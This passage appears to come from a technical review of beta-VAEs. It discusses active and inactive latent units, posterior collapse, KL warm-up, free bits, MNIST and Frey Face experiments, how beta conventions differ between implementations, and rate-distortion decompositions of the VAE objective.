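- A passive unit has a posterior variance that stays close to 1 and a posterior mean that stays close to 0.
- A mixed unit behaves like an active unit for some inputs and like a passive unit for others.

A mixed unit might encode a property that only some images have. Checking this would require sorting the images separately for every unit, so in practice researchers label a unit mixed if it is neither active nor passive. This mislabels some units when the KL penalty is strong, because they fit none of the three descriptions. For example, a unit with sigma² = 0.8 for every image would count as mixed even though it never switches between active and passive.

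### An entropy test, and what inactive units still contain

Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026), in *Entropy-Based Characterisation of the Polarised Regime in Latent Variable Models*, propose a test that doesn't depend on the prior. They estimate the entropy of each unit's posterior mean across the dataset, which measures how spread out and unpredictable the means are, and count the unit as active if the entropy is above a threshold. For a given variance, a normal distribution has the highest possible entropy, h, so

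average of mu² ≥ variance of mu ≥ e^(2h) / (2πe)

High entropy therefore forces the KL term up, but a small sigma can also make the KL term large even when the means barely move.

Clapham and colleagues trained convolutional beta-VAEs on MNIST, smallNORB (photographs of toys) and dSprites (the hearts, ovals and squares mentioned earlier), with beta set to 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. When a polarised regime was present, the units' entropies split into a high group and a cluster near zero, consistently across datasets and random seeds. Some units gained entropy early in training and lost it later, as if they had been useful at first and then become redundant.

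The test can't cleanly separate active units from mixed ones, because the posterior means vary a lot in both cases. On smallNORB, the plain variance of the means separated them slightly better, but still not cleanly. Clapham and colleagues suggest also looking at the entropy of the posterior variance. The entropy is low for a unit that is always on or always off, and highest for one that is on for half the images. Researchers also have to choose the threshold by judgement, because no value carries over between datasets and architectures.

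The entropy test's main advantage is that it works on autoencoders with no prior and no noise. Clapham and colleagues found a clear split in least-volume autoencoders, which penalise the volume that the codes occupy and limit how steeply the decoder can respond to them. They found none in autoencoders with only a squared penalty on the code. This fits the earlier argument that a squared penalty can't switch units off by itself, because the network can shrink the code and enlarge the decoder weights. Limiting the decoder's steepness prevents this without noise.

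Clapham and colleagues also tested whether inactive units still carry information. They trained a logistic regression classifier on the posterior means, adding units in order of entropy. With the raw means, accuracy stopped improving once all the active units were included. When they first rescaled the units to a comparable size, accuracy kept rising slightly as they added inactive ones. They conclude that collapse is often "a matter of scale rather than absolute information removal". For beta-VAEs, they show this only on smallNORB.

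I think the explanation is that the classifier receives mu without the noise, while the decoder receives mu plus noise. If the means have a variance of 0.0001 and the noise has a variance of about 1, the unit transmits only about 0.00005 nats to the decoder. For the classifier, rescaling multiplies mu by 100. Training puts little pressure on the encoder to make mu exactly constant, so a faint trace of the image can remain. This trace need not have helped reduce the training loss, since even a random function of the pixels can help a classifier a little.

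Whether to discard inactive units therefore depends on the purpose. Burda and colleagues' deletion test showed that they make almost no difference to reconstructing or generating images. They can, however, distort an analysis of the posterior means. Standardising every unit to the same variance, a common preparatory step, magnifies the small variation left in their means, and correlations ignore scale anyway. *The Polarised Regime of Variational Autoencoders* (Bonheme, 2023) tracked a beta-VAE with beta = 8 on dSprites through 300 snapshots of training and found that the passive units' means were the ones most often correlated with other units. Including them could make the code seem more redundant than the one the decoder uses. An inactive unit also doesn't prove that the encoder has lost all trace of a property.

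### Causes other than beta

A unit can be inactive because the network has more units than the data needs. Yeung and colleagues trained ordinary VAEs on MNIST with 50, 100 and 200 latent units, and each ended up with 20 active units.

The number of active units also depends on the rest of the network. The next table gives Yeung and colleagues' results for other MNIST networks at beta = 1, with 500 neurons in each hidden layer. The score in brackets roughly measures the quality of generated images, and higher is better.

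| Latent units | Active, 1 hidden layer | Active, 2 hidden layers | Active, 3 hidden layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 8 (283) | 8 (292) | 8 (325) |
| 24 | 22 (213) | 11 (273) | 8 (305) |
| 48 | 24 (213) | 13 (267) | 8 (308) |

Adding two hidden layers cut the number of active units from 24 to 8 in the largest network, with no change in beta. The scores also improved, so the deeper networks probably needed fewer units to describe a digit.

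Units can also fall silent because the decoder is strong enough to do without the code. Bowman and colleagues modeled sentences with a decoder that predicts each word from the words before it, which can work fairly well without the code. Unless the code improves the prediction by more than its KL penalty, every unit's posterior collapses to the prior. Lowering beta reduces the penalty but doesn't make the code more useful.

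The form of the approximate posterior also affects how many units are active. Burda and colleagues compared the VAE with an importance weighted autoencoder, which has the same architecture but draws several codes per image and gives more weight to those that explain it well. This gives a tighter bound on the log-likelihood and penalizes the approximate posterior less for differing from the exact one. They trained one network with each objective on MNIST, then swapped the objectives and continued training. The network first trained as a VAE went from 19 active units to 22, and the one first trained with importance weighting went from 25 to 23.

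Since the VAE objective switched off units that were already working, poor optimisation can't be the whole explanation. But the final counts also depended on where training started, so optimisation played some part. In the linear model, the bound doesn't switch off units in this way, because the encoder can match the exact posterior.

Finally, units can fall silent because training gets stuck. Yeung and colleagues argue that the decoder is so poor at first that the easiest way to improve the objective is to move units to the prior, and that reviving them later is "almost impossible". Sicks and colleagues summarise work in which He and colleagues found that the encoder lags behind the exact posterior early in training, and proposed training the encoder separately so that it can catch up.

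Asperti's evidence suggests that inactivity is partly reversible. Asperti added increasing noise to one active unit until its reconstruction gain fell below its KL term and the unit collapsed. After Asperti removed the noise, the network began using the unit again within several epochs (passes through the data). Asperti had to keep the other inactive units off during the experiment, because the network would otherwise have revived one of them as a replacement. The network had already learned to use this unit, though, and a unit that never became useful may be harder to revive.

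According to Sicks and colleagues, *The Usual Suspects? Reassessing Blame for VAE Posterior Collapse* (Dai, Wang and Wipf, 2020) distinguishes several types of collapse and shows that bad local minima in deep autoencoders can cause it, apart from any effect of the KL term. If the network can't learn to reconstruct the images from the code, using the code adds more to the KL penalty than it takes off the reconstruction error, even at a modest beta. Training the same architecture with beta = 0 is a useful check. If it still reconstructs badly, lowering beta is unlikely to fix the problem.

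### KL warm-up and free bits

KL warm-up, the method of Bowman and colleagues mentioned earlier, starts the KL weight at or near zero and raises it during training. While the weight is low, units incur little penalty for carrying information, so the decoder can learn to use them.

As Sicks and colleagues argue, warming up beta can't change the final number of active units if training reaches the optimum, because only the final beta appears in their formula for the variance of a unit's means. In the five-direction example, a warm-up to beta = 4 would let the fifth unit encode something while beta was below 1.5, but the unit would switch off as beta rose further.

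However, the MNIST results of Lucas and colleagues suggest that deep networks don't always reach the optimum. Warm-up can therefore help units that would otherwise get stuck, but it can't keep a unit active if the final objective doesn't favour using it.

Free bits, which Kingma and colleagues proposed in 2016, changes the objective itself. It sets a minimum for the KL term of a unit or group of units and ignores the term's gradient below that level, so information up to the minimum is not penalized. With a minimum of 0.1 nats per unit, the fifth unit in the example would stay active at beta = 4. It would carry exactly 0.1 nats, and its means would have a variance of about 0.18, well above Burda and colleagues' cut-off. The number of active units in such a network is a poor indicator of beta, since the minimum keeps weak units active.

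### Over-pruning or self-regularisation

Researchers disagree about whether inactive units are a fault. Yeung and colleagues call this inactivity over-pruning and observed it even in models that underfit the data, where spare units could presumably have helped. They also argue that active units, whose posteriors lie far from the prior, make generation worse, because new images come from codes drawn from the prior. This second argument is weaker, because generation depends on how a unit's values are distributed over all images, and that distribution can match the prior even if the posterior for each image is narrow.

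In Yeung and colleagues' own results, more active units don't necessarily make a better model. Lowering the KL weight below 1 activated more units and made reconstructions sharper, but generated images remained poor. Randomly dropping latent units during training also kept more of them active, but the extra units duplicated information. Yeung and colleagues attribute the falling scores of larger VAEs to over-pruning, yet in the table above, the score for one hidden layer fell from 283 to 213 as the number of active units rose from 8 to 22.

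Their alternative, the epitomic VAE, provides better support for their view. Each image uses only one small group of latent units, and different images use different groups, so a unit can be useful without adding a KL penalty for every image. With 200 latent units on MNIST, this model's estimated log-likelihood was 1.56 nats per image higher than the ordinary VAE's. The data could therefore support more than the 20 units that the ordinary VAE used.

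Asperti prefers to call over-pruning "sparsity" and regards it as useful self-regularisation. On this view, the KL term makes the network concentrate on the most important features and lowers the risk of overfitting. It also helps in choosing the number of latent units, since one can add units until some stay inactive and then remove the surplus. Asperti argues that anyone who claims to have fixed over-pruning should show better generative models across many architectures and datasets, which nobody had done at the time.

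However, Asperti's tile experiment shows that the number of inactive units doesn't reliably show how many units the data needs. The fully connected network left 8 of its 16 units inactive and reconstructed the tiles poorly, while a convolutional network left only 4 inactive and reconstructed them very well. In such cases, Asperti advises changing the architecture rather than the KL weight.

Each explanation can hold for different units in the same network. If a unit returns after a warm-up and improves the objective at the final beta, it was off because training had got stuck. If it switches off again at that beta, the objective is better with it off, and keeping it active would require changing the objective, the architecture or the data.

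## What Frey Face and MNIST experiments show

Kingma and Welling tested the first VAEs on two sets of small greyscale images, and researchers still use both to study latent units. Frey Face contains 1,965 frames from a video of one man's face, each 28 pixels high and 20 pixels wide. MNIST contains 70,000 handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, normally split into 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.

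Neither dataset comes with a full list of generative factors. MNIST has labels for the digit in each image but not for its slant, width or stroke thickness, and Frey Face has no labels. Tests of disentanglement usually need images in which one known factor stays fixed while the others vary, which neither dataset can supply. The experiments below are therefore better evidence about how many units stay active than about what those units represent, which the experimenters mostly judged by looking at decoded images.

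### Surplus units and overfitting

Kingma and Welling trained VAEs with different numbers of latent units on MNIST and Frey Face, at beta = 1. The encoder and decoder each had one hidden layer, with 500 neurons for MNIST and 200 for Frey Face. They used fewer neurons for Frey Face because it has few images and they wanted to prevent overfitting. However, extra latent units did not cause overfitting on either dataset. They attributed this to the regularising effect of the objective.

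Pastrana (2022), in *Disentangling Variational Autoencoders*, repeated the MNIST part with 3, 5, 10, 20 and 200 latent units. Results on training and test images stayed close to each other even with 200 units, and the objective barely improved beyond 10.

The Frey Face result is weaker evidence because consecutive video frames are almost identical. A test set drawn at random from the same video would mostly contain near-copies of training images, so a network that had memorised its training images could do well on it.

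The absence of overfitting also doesn't show that the surplus units were inactive, and Kingma and Welling didn't count active units. Pastrana found that the KL term's share of the objective rose from about 6% with 3 units to 25% with 200, and attributed this to the accumulated penalty for fitting more units to the prior. But a unit whose posterior matches the prior adds nothing to the KL term. The extra KL must come from units whose posteriors differ from the prior, so the larger networks were using more than three units.

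### How many units MNIST needs at beta = 1

In Asperti's fully connected VAE, which had 16 latent units and hidden layers of 256, 32 and 24 neurons, 8 latent units were active after training on MNIST. The means of the inactive units had variances below 0.0002, and their average posterior variances were between 0.96 and 1.00. For the active units, the means had variances of about 0.95 or more, and the average posterior variances were between 0.006 and 0.057. These variances correspond to roughly 1.4 to 2.5 nats per active unit, or about 16 nats in total. When Asperti set the inactive units to zero before decoding, the generated digits looked exactly the same.

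A convolutional network with 16 latent units used 13 of them. According to Asperti, the latent units of a convolutional network tend to encode different parts of the image, so fewer become useless to the decoder.

Dai and colleagues varied the size of the code instead. They trained on all 70,000 images with ten code sizes from 3 to 40 units, and repeated each run ten times. They counted a unit as used if its column of first-layer decoder weights was at least 5% as long as the longest column. The number of used units levelled off once the code had about 15 units. An ordinary autoencoder with no KL term used every unit at every code size.

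They also tested this way of counting on artificial data with a known number of dimensions. They made each data point by passing 20 random numbers through a neural network that produced 400 values, then trained VAEs with 30 latent units on the data. With three hidden layers in the decoder, the VAEs used 20 units, the correct number. With one hidden layer they used about 21, and with a linear decoder they used all 30. Counting active units can therefore recover the true number of dimensions, but only if the decoder is flexible enough to follow the shape of the data.

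In *Bayesian Imaging with Data-Driven Priors Encoded by Neural Networks*, Holden, Pereyra and Zygalakis (2021) trained VAEs with different code sizes on MNIST to choose a code size for a model that restores damaged images. For each VAE, they added up the variances of the posterior means over all latent units. This total is close to the number of units if every unit is strongly active. Above 12 units, the total fell short of the number of units and the loss on held-out images stopped improving much, so they chose 12.

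Asperti's 16-unit network would have a total of 7.8 on this measure, which is close to its count of 8 active units. But ten active units would also total 8 if the mean of each had a variance of 0.8, so the total can differ from the number of active units.

| Study | Network | Latent units available | Units in use | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asperti | Fully connected | 16 | 8 | Variance of each unit's means |
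| Asperti | Convolutional | 16 | 13 | Number of units zeroed out |
| Dai and colleagues | Fully connected | 3 to 40 | Levels off near 15 | Length of decoder columns |
| Holden and colleagues | Fully connected | Varied | About 12 | Total variance of means, held-out loss |

Architecture explains part of the spread. Asperti's two networks differ by five units on the same images, and Yeung and colleagues found counts from 8 to 24 as they changed the code size and the number of hidden layers.

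The assumed pixel noise probably matters too. Asperti used a squared error, which amounts to a fixed noise variance. In Dai and colleagues' network, the noise variance for each pixel of each image was equal to its own squared error. A pixel that the decoder already reproduces well then has very little assumed noise, so small further improvements raise the likelihood a lot, which should keep weak units active. Holden and colleagues let the decoder compute a noise variance from the code. Because changing the noise variance is equivalent to changing beta, these networks put different pressure on their latent units even though beta is 1 in all of them.

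The counts of 8, 12, 13 and 15 each apply to a particular combination of network, noise model and counting rule, so they are not competing estimates of how many dimensions MNIST has.

### Raising beta on MNIST

Pastrana trained networks with 10 latent units at beta = 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20, using Kingma and Welling's architecture and 200 passes through the training images. As beta increased, reconstructions became blurrier but kept the main features of the digits, until the digits were unrecognisable at beta = 20.

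Pastrana then made latent traversals at beta = 10. Changing units 2, 3, 6 or 10 had no visible effect, which leaves six active units. An earlier account of the project, Princeton University's *Disentangling Variational Autoencoders* (2020), names units 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 as responsible for most of the changes. Unit 1 is on neither list, so it probably had a weak effect, and the number of active units is five or six depending on whether it is included.

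The linear theory predicts almost the same number. In the approximation by Sicks and colleagues for black-and-white pixels, a unit stays active if the variance along its principal direction is above beta/4. With MNIST pixels scaled to run from 0 to 1, the six largest variances are about 5.1, 3.7, 3.3, 2.8, 2.6 and 2.3. At beta = 10 the threshold is 2.5, so five directions exceed it. At beta = 20 the threshold is 5.0, and only the first direction exceeds it, by a small margin. The predicted variance of that unit's means is about 0.02, so the code would carry almost no information.

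The agreement at beta = 10 may be partly luck, since Pastrana's decoder was nonlinear and Sicks and colleagues found that nonlinear decoders use fewer units than predicted. The limit near 20 has more support. In the experiment by Sicks and colleagues described earlier, all 40 units were inactive at beta = 20. *Analyzing Generative Models by Manifold Entropic Metrics* (2024) used a convolutional architecture designed for MNIST. With 10 latent units, the code became uninformative above beta = 20, and with 100 units, the models broke down at a beta of about 20 to 30. The theory also predicts that the limit depends little on code size, because the unit for the largest variance switches off last.

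One result doesn't fit the linear rule. *Enhancing variational generation through self-decomposition* (2022) describes a VAE that builds each image by combining separately generated parts. With 32 latent units and beta = 8 on MNIST, only 2 to 5 units were inactive at the end of training, which leaves 27 to 30 active. The linear rule predicts about six. The paper mentions "starting with" a beta of 8, so the weight may have fallen during training. The loss may also be scaled differently.

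| Beta | Latent units | Study | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 32 | *Enhancing variational generation through self-decomposition* | 27 to 30 active |
| 10 | 10 | Pastrana | 5 or 6 active |
| 10, with digit labels | 10 | Pastrana | 3 active |
| 20 | 10 | Pastrana | Digits unrecognisable |
| 20 | 40 | Sicks and colleagues | None active |
| Above 20 | 10 | *Analyzing Generative Models by Manifold Entropic Metrics* | Code uninformative |

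Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Influential Factors in Variational Autoencoders*, also trained a beta-VAE with beta = 10 on MNIST. They estimated how much information each unit carried about the image and found that many carried almost none. Traversing one of these units had little effect on the image. They warn that a unit's variance doesn't reveal whether it matters. This is true of the variance of z itself, which includes the noise and is close to 1 for both active and inactive units. But the variance of the posterior means, which Burda and colleagues use, does distinguish active units from inactive ones.

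### What the remaining units did on MNIST

The units that stayed active at beta = 10 didn't each control one recognisable property. In Pastrana's traversals, moving unit 9 turned an 8 into a 6 in one direction and into a 3 in the other. Pastrana concluded that single generative factors were still hard to identify.

The range of the traversals exaggerates this somewhat. Pastrana moved each unit from −5 to 5, whereas Higgins and colleagues used −3 to 3. Fewer than one in a million draws from the prior lie beyond 5 in either direction, so the images at the ends of a row show how the decoder extrapolates to codes it hardly ever received in training. Still, the network has to encode which digit an image shows, and without labels it can only do so in the latent units.

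Pastrana next supplied the digit's label to both the encoder and the decoder. At beta = 10, seven of the ten units now had no effect. The other three controlled line weight, tilt and width, and they kept the same roles whichever digit Pastrana used. (The 2020 account calls the third property scale.)

The likely reason is that, with the label supplied, the code no longer had to encode which digit it was. Distinguishing ten equally common digits takes ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. A digit's identity is also awkward to store in a normally distributed unit, because the unit varies continuously and has to pass through in-between shapes on the way from one digit to another. The remaining variation was mostly continuous, so it suited such units much better.

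Pastrana takes the result as support for the view that disentanglement requires some supervision. The supervision was quite limited, though. The network found line weight, tilt and width even though the labels contained nothing about them.

It is less clear how much beta contributed. Pastrana trained labelled networks at beta = 1, 3, 5 and 10 and judged beta = 10 the clearest, but of these four, the paper shows traversals only for beta = 10. It gives no disentanglement score and doesn't report repeated runs. A fairer test would compare traversals of labelled networks at beta = 1 and beta = 10 over several random seeds.

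### Raising beta on Frey Face

In the master's thesis *Understanding Variational Autoencoders and Disentanglement Metrics*, Hassan (2022) trained convolutional VAEs with 2, 3 and 5 latent units on Frey Face. Beta ranged from 0.000001 to 1,000 in tenfold steps, and each network trained for ten passes through the data.

With two latent units and beta below 0.01, the faces in a 6 by 6 decoded grid varied clearly, and Hassan could recognise head orientation and smile as two separate dimensions. At 0.01 and above, the faces were indistinguishable. The training loss fell steadily at the lower values and stayed almost flat at the higher ones. Results with 3 and 5 units were similar. Hassan didn't count active units, but a decoder that ignores the whole latent code would produce faces that all look the same.

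Hassan nevertheless concludes that a higher beta gives better disentanglement. Hassan's evidence is that the distance between two covariance matrices (tables of the latent units' variances and covariances), averaged over all images, shrinks as beta rises. The first matrix is the encoder's covariance for a single image, which contains only the noise. The second is the covariance of sampled codes, apparently pooled over the dataset.

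The pooled covariance combines the noise and the spread of the posterior means. Subtracting the noise leaves approximately the covariance of the means. Hassan's distance therefore roughly measures activity, much like Burda and colleagues' test, and it shrinks when units become inactive.

Suppose two units each have a noise variance of 0.01 and uncorrelated means with a variance of 0.99. The distance, a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), is then

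√(0.99² + 0.99²) = 1.40

If both units collapse to the prior, the distance is 0, so a network that encodes nothing would get a perfect score. The distance also doesn't show whether units line up with factors. If one unit encodes head orientation and the other encodes smile, the distance is 1.40, and it stays 1.40 if we rotate the code by 45 degrees so that each unit mixes the two.

Hassan also plots sampled codes against the prior and finds that they match it better at high beta. Collapse would also produce this match, since codes sampled from posteriors that equal the prior follow the prior. Later in the thesis, Hassan describes two established measures that do use known factors, and notes that correlations between latent units aren't enough to measure disentanglement.

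If anything, the decoded faces suggest the opposite, because Hassan could recognise two separate properties only at the lower values of beta, where the covariance distance was larger. But the networks at higher beta had no visible variation left to disentangle, so this doesn't show that a low beta is better for disentanglement either.

### Why beta values don't transfer between experiments

Pastrana's network still had five or six active units at beta = 10, while Hassan's faces stopped varying at beta = 0.01. Much of this gap may come from whether the reconstruction error is summed or averaged, as described earlier. Code can also average the KL term over the latent units.

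Let N be the number of pixels and M the number of latent units. Multiplying the whole loss by N doesn't change which network parameters minimize it, so we can convert the KL weight in each version to the equivalent beta for a fully summed loss. The last column does this for a KL weight of 0.01 on Frey Face, where N = 560 and M = 2.

| Reconstruction error | KL term | Equivalent beta in a summed loss | For a weight of 0.01 |
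| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summed | Summed | beta | 0.01 |
| Averaged over pixels | Summed | beta · N | 5.6 |
| Averaged over pixels | Averaged over units | beta · N / M | 2.8 |

Pastrana's code almost certainly sums the reconstruction loss over pixels, because the objective at beta = 5 was about −160 per image. If the code had averaged over pixels, even a decoder that gave every pixel a 50% chance of being white would have had a reconstruction loss of only 0.69.

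Hassan's thesis doesn't state whether the reconstruction loss is summed or averaged over the 560 pixels. If it is averaged and the KL term is summed, then a KL weight of 0.01 corresponds to a beta of 5.6 in a summed loss, which is no longer surprising. This is an inference, but Kingma and Welling's work gives it some support. They trained a two-unit VAE on the same dataset at beta = 1 and its decoded faces varied visibly, whereas in Hassan's experiment beta = 1 was a hundred times too high.

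Two other differences could account for part of the gap. Kingma and Welling's decoder learned its noise variance, which can keep units active. Hassan also trained for only ten passes through 1,965 images, a total of fewer than 20,000 images processed, compared with about 12 million in Pastrana's runs. Units just below their switch-off point are slow to become active, so some of Hassan's networks might have recovered with more training.

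If the inference is right, Hassan's steps were also too coarse to test the beta-VAE. The values 0.001 and 0.01 would correspond to betas of 0.56 and 5.6, so the experiment would have skipped the range from 1 to 5. Head orientation and smile would have appeared only at settings below the ordinary VAE's beta of 1.

The beta at which a unit switches off also depends on the pixel scale. Using pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies every variance in the data by 255², or 65,025. In the linear model with squared error and a fixed noise variance, each unit then switches off at a beta 65,025 times higher.

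Outside these two datasets, *Disentangled Latent Spaces for Reduced Order Models using Deterministic Autoencoders* (2025) trained a beta-VAE with 10 latent units and a beta of only 0.0001 on snapshots of a physical system. Changing the two most active units altered the output, but changing the third most active made no significant difference. Judging by beta alone, one would expect this network to have far more active units than Pastrana's.

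For comparisons, Higgins and colleagues use a normalised beta, beta · M / N, which is the KL weight in code that averages both loss terms. It is about 0.01 for their network with ten latent units and beta = 4, trained on 64 by 64 images of simple shapes. For Pastrana's network at beta = 10, it is 0.13, about 13 times as high.

Dividing by N makes sense if one dataset contains enlarged copies of the images in another. Replacing every pixel with a 2 by 2 block of identical pixels quadruples both N and the variance along each principal direction, so in the linear model each unit switches off at four times the original beta. But adding a blank border increases N without changing the variances.

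The factor M is harder to justify for predicting which units switch off. Going from 10 to 20 latent units doubles the normalised beta, but the linear threshold doesn't depend on the number of units. MNIST networks with 10, 40 and 100 units all stopped encoding useful information at a beta of roughly 20 to 30, even though their normalised betas at that point would differ by a factor of about ten.

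The average KL term is easier to compare between experiments than beta is, because it doesn't depend on how the code weights or averages the loss, provided that researchers report it in nats, summed over units and without the factor beta. The same beta, such as 10, might mean different things in two VAEs, but the 16 nats in Asperti's network would mean the same thing in any other VAE.

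## The trade-off between reconstruction and information, and attempts to soften it

The average KL term, or rate, limits how much information a beta-VAE's code can carry. The distortion is the average reconstruction error in nats, which is the reconstruction term with its sign reversed. Alemi and colleagues plot each trained network as a point, with rate and distortion as the coordinates. For a given architecture, the best achievable points form a curve, and beta determines a network's position on it.

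### Beta as the slope of a curve

With R for the rate and D for the distortion, training a beta-VAE minimises

D + beta · R

*Interpreting Rate-Distortion of Variational Autoencoder and Using Model Uncertainty for Anomaly Detection* (2020) points out that the lowest possible distortion is a convex function of the rate and never increases with it. Each additional nat of information therefore reduces the distortion less than the one before. The objective is lowest where the curve has slope −beta, which is where one more nat would reduce the distortion by only beta nats. A higher beta moves this point to a lower rate and a higher distortion. *How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents* (2026) traces the curve by training the same model at different values of beta.

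No architecture can go below a certain limit. Let H be the entropy of the data and I(x;z) the mutual information between image and code, meaning how much the code reveals about the image. Alemi and colleagues show that

H − D ≤ I(x;z) ≤ R

The distortion D is therefore at least H − R, where H is the entropy of the data and R is the rate. When the code carries fewer nats, the decoder has less information from which to reconstruct the image.

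They trained 12 architectures on black-and-white MNIST. The table shows four runs of one architecture, which had a learned prior and a PixelCNN++ decoder. This decoder is a powerful network that predicts each pixel from the pixels before it.

| Beta | Rate (nats) | Distortion (nats) | Sum | Reconstructed digit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | 161 | Almost identical to the input |
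| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | 128 | Same digit in the same style |
| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | 80.3 | Same digit and stroke width, other details differ |
| 1.1 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | 80.6 | Unrelated to the input |

On a convex curve, the slope between two neighbouring runs (ignoring the minus sign) should lie between their two betas. The last two slopes, 0.58 and 1.05, do. The first, 0.09, is slightly too low, so the run at beta = 0.1 didn't quite reach its best point.

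The bottom row also shows that a low rate doesn't always cause blur. Most of the decoders discussed so far predict each pixel separately once they have the code. If the code can't distinguish between several images, such a decoder's best output is their average, which is blurry. A PixelCNN++ decoder can instead produce a sharp digit unrelated to the input, as in one example where the input was an 8 and the output was a 3.

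With such a flexible decoder, beta also gives only crude control over how much information the code carries. Raising beta from 1.0 to 1.1 removed all 6.2 nats. If the decoder were infinitely flexible, the curve would become the straight line D = H − R. Every point on that line has the same value at beta = 1, so the ordinary VAE objective is equal for a code that carries all the information about the input and one that carries none.

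Alemi and colleagues showed this on artificial data that contained 0.5 nats of information about a hidden binary variable. An ordinary VAE matched the data distribution but had a rate of only 0.0002 nats. When they trained the same model to minimise D + |0.5 − R|, which required knowing the right rate in advance, it reached a rate of 0.4999 nats and separated the variable's two values.

### What the KL term contains

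Not all of the rate is information. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, split it with the help of the pooled posterior, q(z), which is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset. (To draw from it, pick an image at random and then draw a code from that image's posterior.) The ratio q(z|x)/p(z) equals q(z|x)/q(z) times q(z)/p(z), and taking logarithms and averaging gives

average KL = I(x;z) + KL(q(z) || p(z))

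The second part measures how far the overall distribution of codes is from the prior. The unit described earlier has little noise but the same mean for every image, so its entire KL term falls in this part.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, split the second part again:

KL(q(z) || p(z)) = KL(q(z) || ∏ q(z_j)) + Σ KL(q(z_j) || p(z_j))

Here q(z_j) is the pooled distribution of unit j alone. The first term on the right is the total correlation. Despite the name, it measures any kind of statistical dependence between units and is zero only if they are independent. The last sum measures how far each unit's pooled distribution is from the prior.

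Raising beta multiplies all three penalties by the same factor. Suppose the pooled values of two units follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9. Their total correlation is −½ ln(1 − 0.81), or 0.83 nats. At beta = 4, removing this dependence improves the objective by 3.3 nats if nothing else changes. But discarding 0.83 nats of information about the object's position also reduces the penalty by 3.3 nats, which improves the objective if the distortion rises by less than that. Kim and Mnih conclude that disentanglement should be best at some intermediate beta, because at very high values too little information remains to recover the factors.

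The linear model with normally distributed data is an extreme case. The pooled posterior at the optimum equals the prior for every beta, so the entire KL term measures the information that the latent units carry about the data. Raising beta then discards information without making the units any more independent.

### The prior that another beta implies

At beta = 1 the objective is a lower bound on the log-likelihood under the stated prior. Hoffman, Riquelme and Johnson (2017), in *The Beta VAE's Implicit Prior*, asked what model a beta below 1 corresponds to. Their answer is approximately an ordinary VAE with a different prior, one that depends on the codes themselves:

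r(z) ∝ q(z)^(1 − beta) · p(z)^beta

Averaged over the dataset, the beta-VAE objective equals the ordinary VAE objective with r(z) as its prior, minus (beta − 1) · I(x;z), plus the logarithm of r(z)'s normalizing constant.

Suppose the codes form two clusters, and codes in the gap between them are 100 times rarer than under the standard normal prior. At beta = 0.5, the implied prior is 10 times less dense in the gap than the standard normal, before normalising, so it partly adapts to where the codes are. At beta = 2, the implied prior is 100 times denser in the gap than the standard normal, so it favours codes that fill the gap.

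Training ignores the normalising constant. Hoffman and colleagues show how to estimate it, and find that VAEs with beta below 1 can achieve a higher likelihood on held-out data than ordinary VAEs. A low beta therefore doesn't necessarily give a worse probabilistic model, though the model may need a different prior from the one in the objective.

Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, rearrange the same objective differently. With a standard normal prior and normal posteriors, a beta-VAE is equivalent, after rescaling its codes, to an ordinary VAE with an added reward of (beta − 1) · ln sigma for each unit, which favours noisier codes when beta is above 1. They conclude that beta mainly controls how much the posteriors of different images overlap, while Chen and colleagues attribute the beta-VAE's success to the penalty on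 total correlation. Both rearrangements are exact, so the algebra can't settle this disagreement.

### From overlapping codes to a rising capacity

Burgess and colleagues also start from the idea that a tight limit on the KL term makes the posteriors of different images overlap, so a code sampled for one image can be decoded as another. If two equally common images have posterior means one standard deviation apart on a single unit, even the best guess about which image produced a code is wrong about 31% of the time.

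Confusing two images does little harm if they are almost the same. Under a tight limit, the least harmful arrangement therefore gives similar images nearby codes and keeps very different images apart. This explains why small steps in the code moved the white spot only slightly at beta = 150, while the ordinary VAE's output sometimes jumped.

Burgess and colleagues next consider which information a network should encode first. With images of a white shape on a black background, a reconstruction off by a few pixels gets a very low likelihood, so the network should encode position first. As the limit on information rises, it should encode position more and more precisely, until another nat about position improves the likelihood less than the first nat about size. It should then begin to encode size, and later the remaining factors.

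They tested this on dSprites with a simplified model that received the true factors instead of an image. The model scaled each factor by a learned amount and added learned noise, and a decoder drew the image from the result. During training, they raised the target for the total KL steadily from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below 5 nats, only the horizontal and vertical positions had a non-zero KL, and each accounted for half of the total. The KL for size began to rise at about 6 nats.

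| Total KL (nats) | What the reconstructions reproduced |
| --- | --- |
| 3.1 | Position |
| 7.3 | Position and size |
| 15.4 | Position, size and shape |
| 23.8 | Position, size, shape and rotation |

The experiment supports the predicted order, but because the model received the factors ready-made, it can't show that an ordinary encoder would find them.

The KL values are also larger than the information the latents carry about the image. Identifying one of the dataset's 737,280 images takes at most ln 737,280, or 13.5 nats, so by the decomposition above, at least 10.3 of the 23.8 nats must come from a mismatch between the pooled posterior and the prior. Some mismatch is expected, since shape has only three values and a precise code for it forms three narrow clusters rather than a normal distribution. "Capacity" here therefore means an upper limit on information, and the latents may carry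 much less.

For the full beta-VAE, Burgess and colleagues replaced the fixed weight with a target, C, and trained it to maximise

E[log p(x|z)] − gamma · |KL(q(z|x) || p(z)) − C|

They set gamma to 1,000, high enough to hold the KL term close to C, and raised C from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps. This returns to the constrained problem from which Higgins and colleagues derived the beta-VAE, with two changes. The limit now loosens during training, which is the opposite of KL warm-up, and the absolute value also penalises a KL term below the target, which prevents complete collapse.

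On a coloured version of dSprites, eight of the ten units stayed active. In the traversals, five of them controlled vertical position, horizontal position, size, shape and rotation, and the other three controlled colour. The reconstructions were hard to tell from the originals by eye. The method also reconstructed chairs well, although it was less clear what the units ought to represent for chairs.

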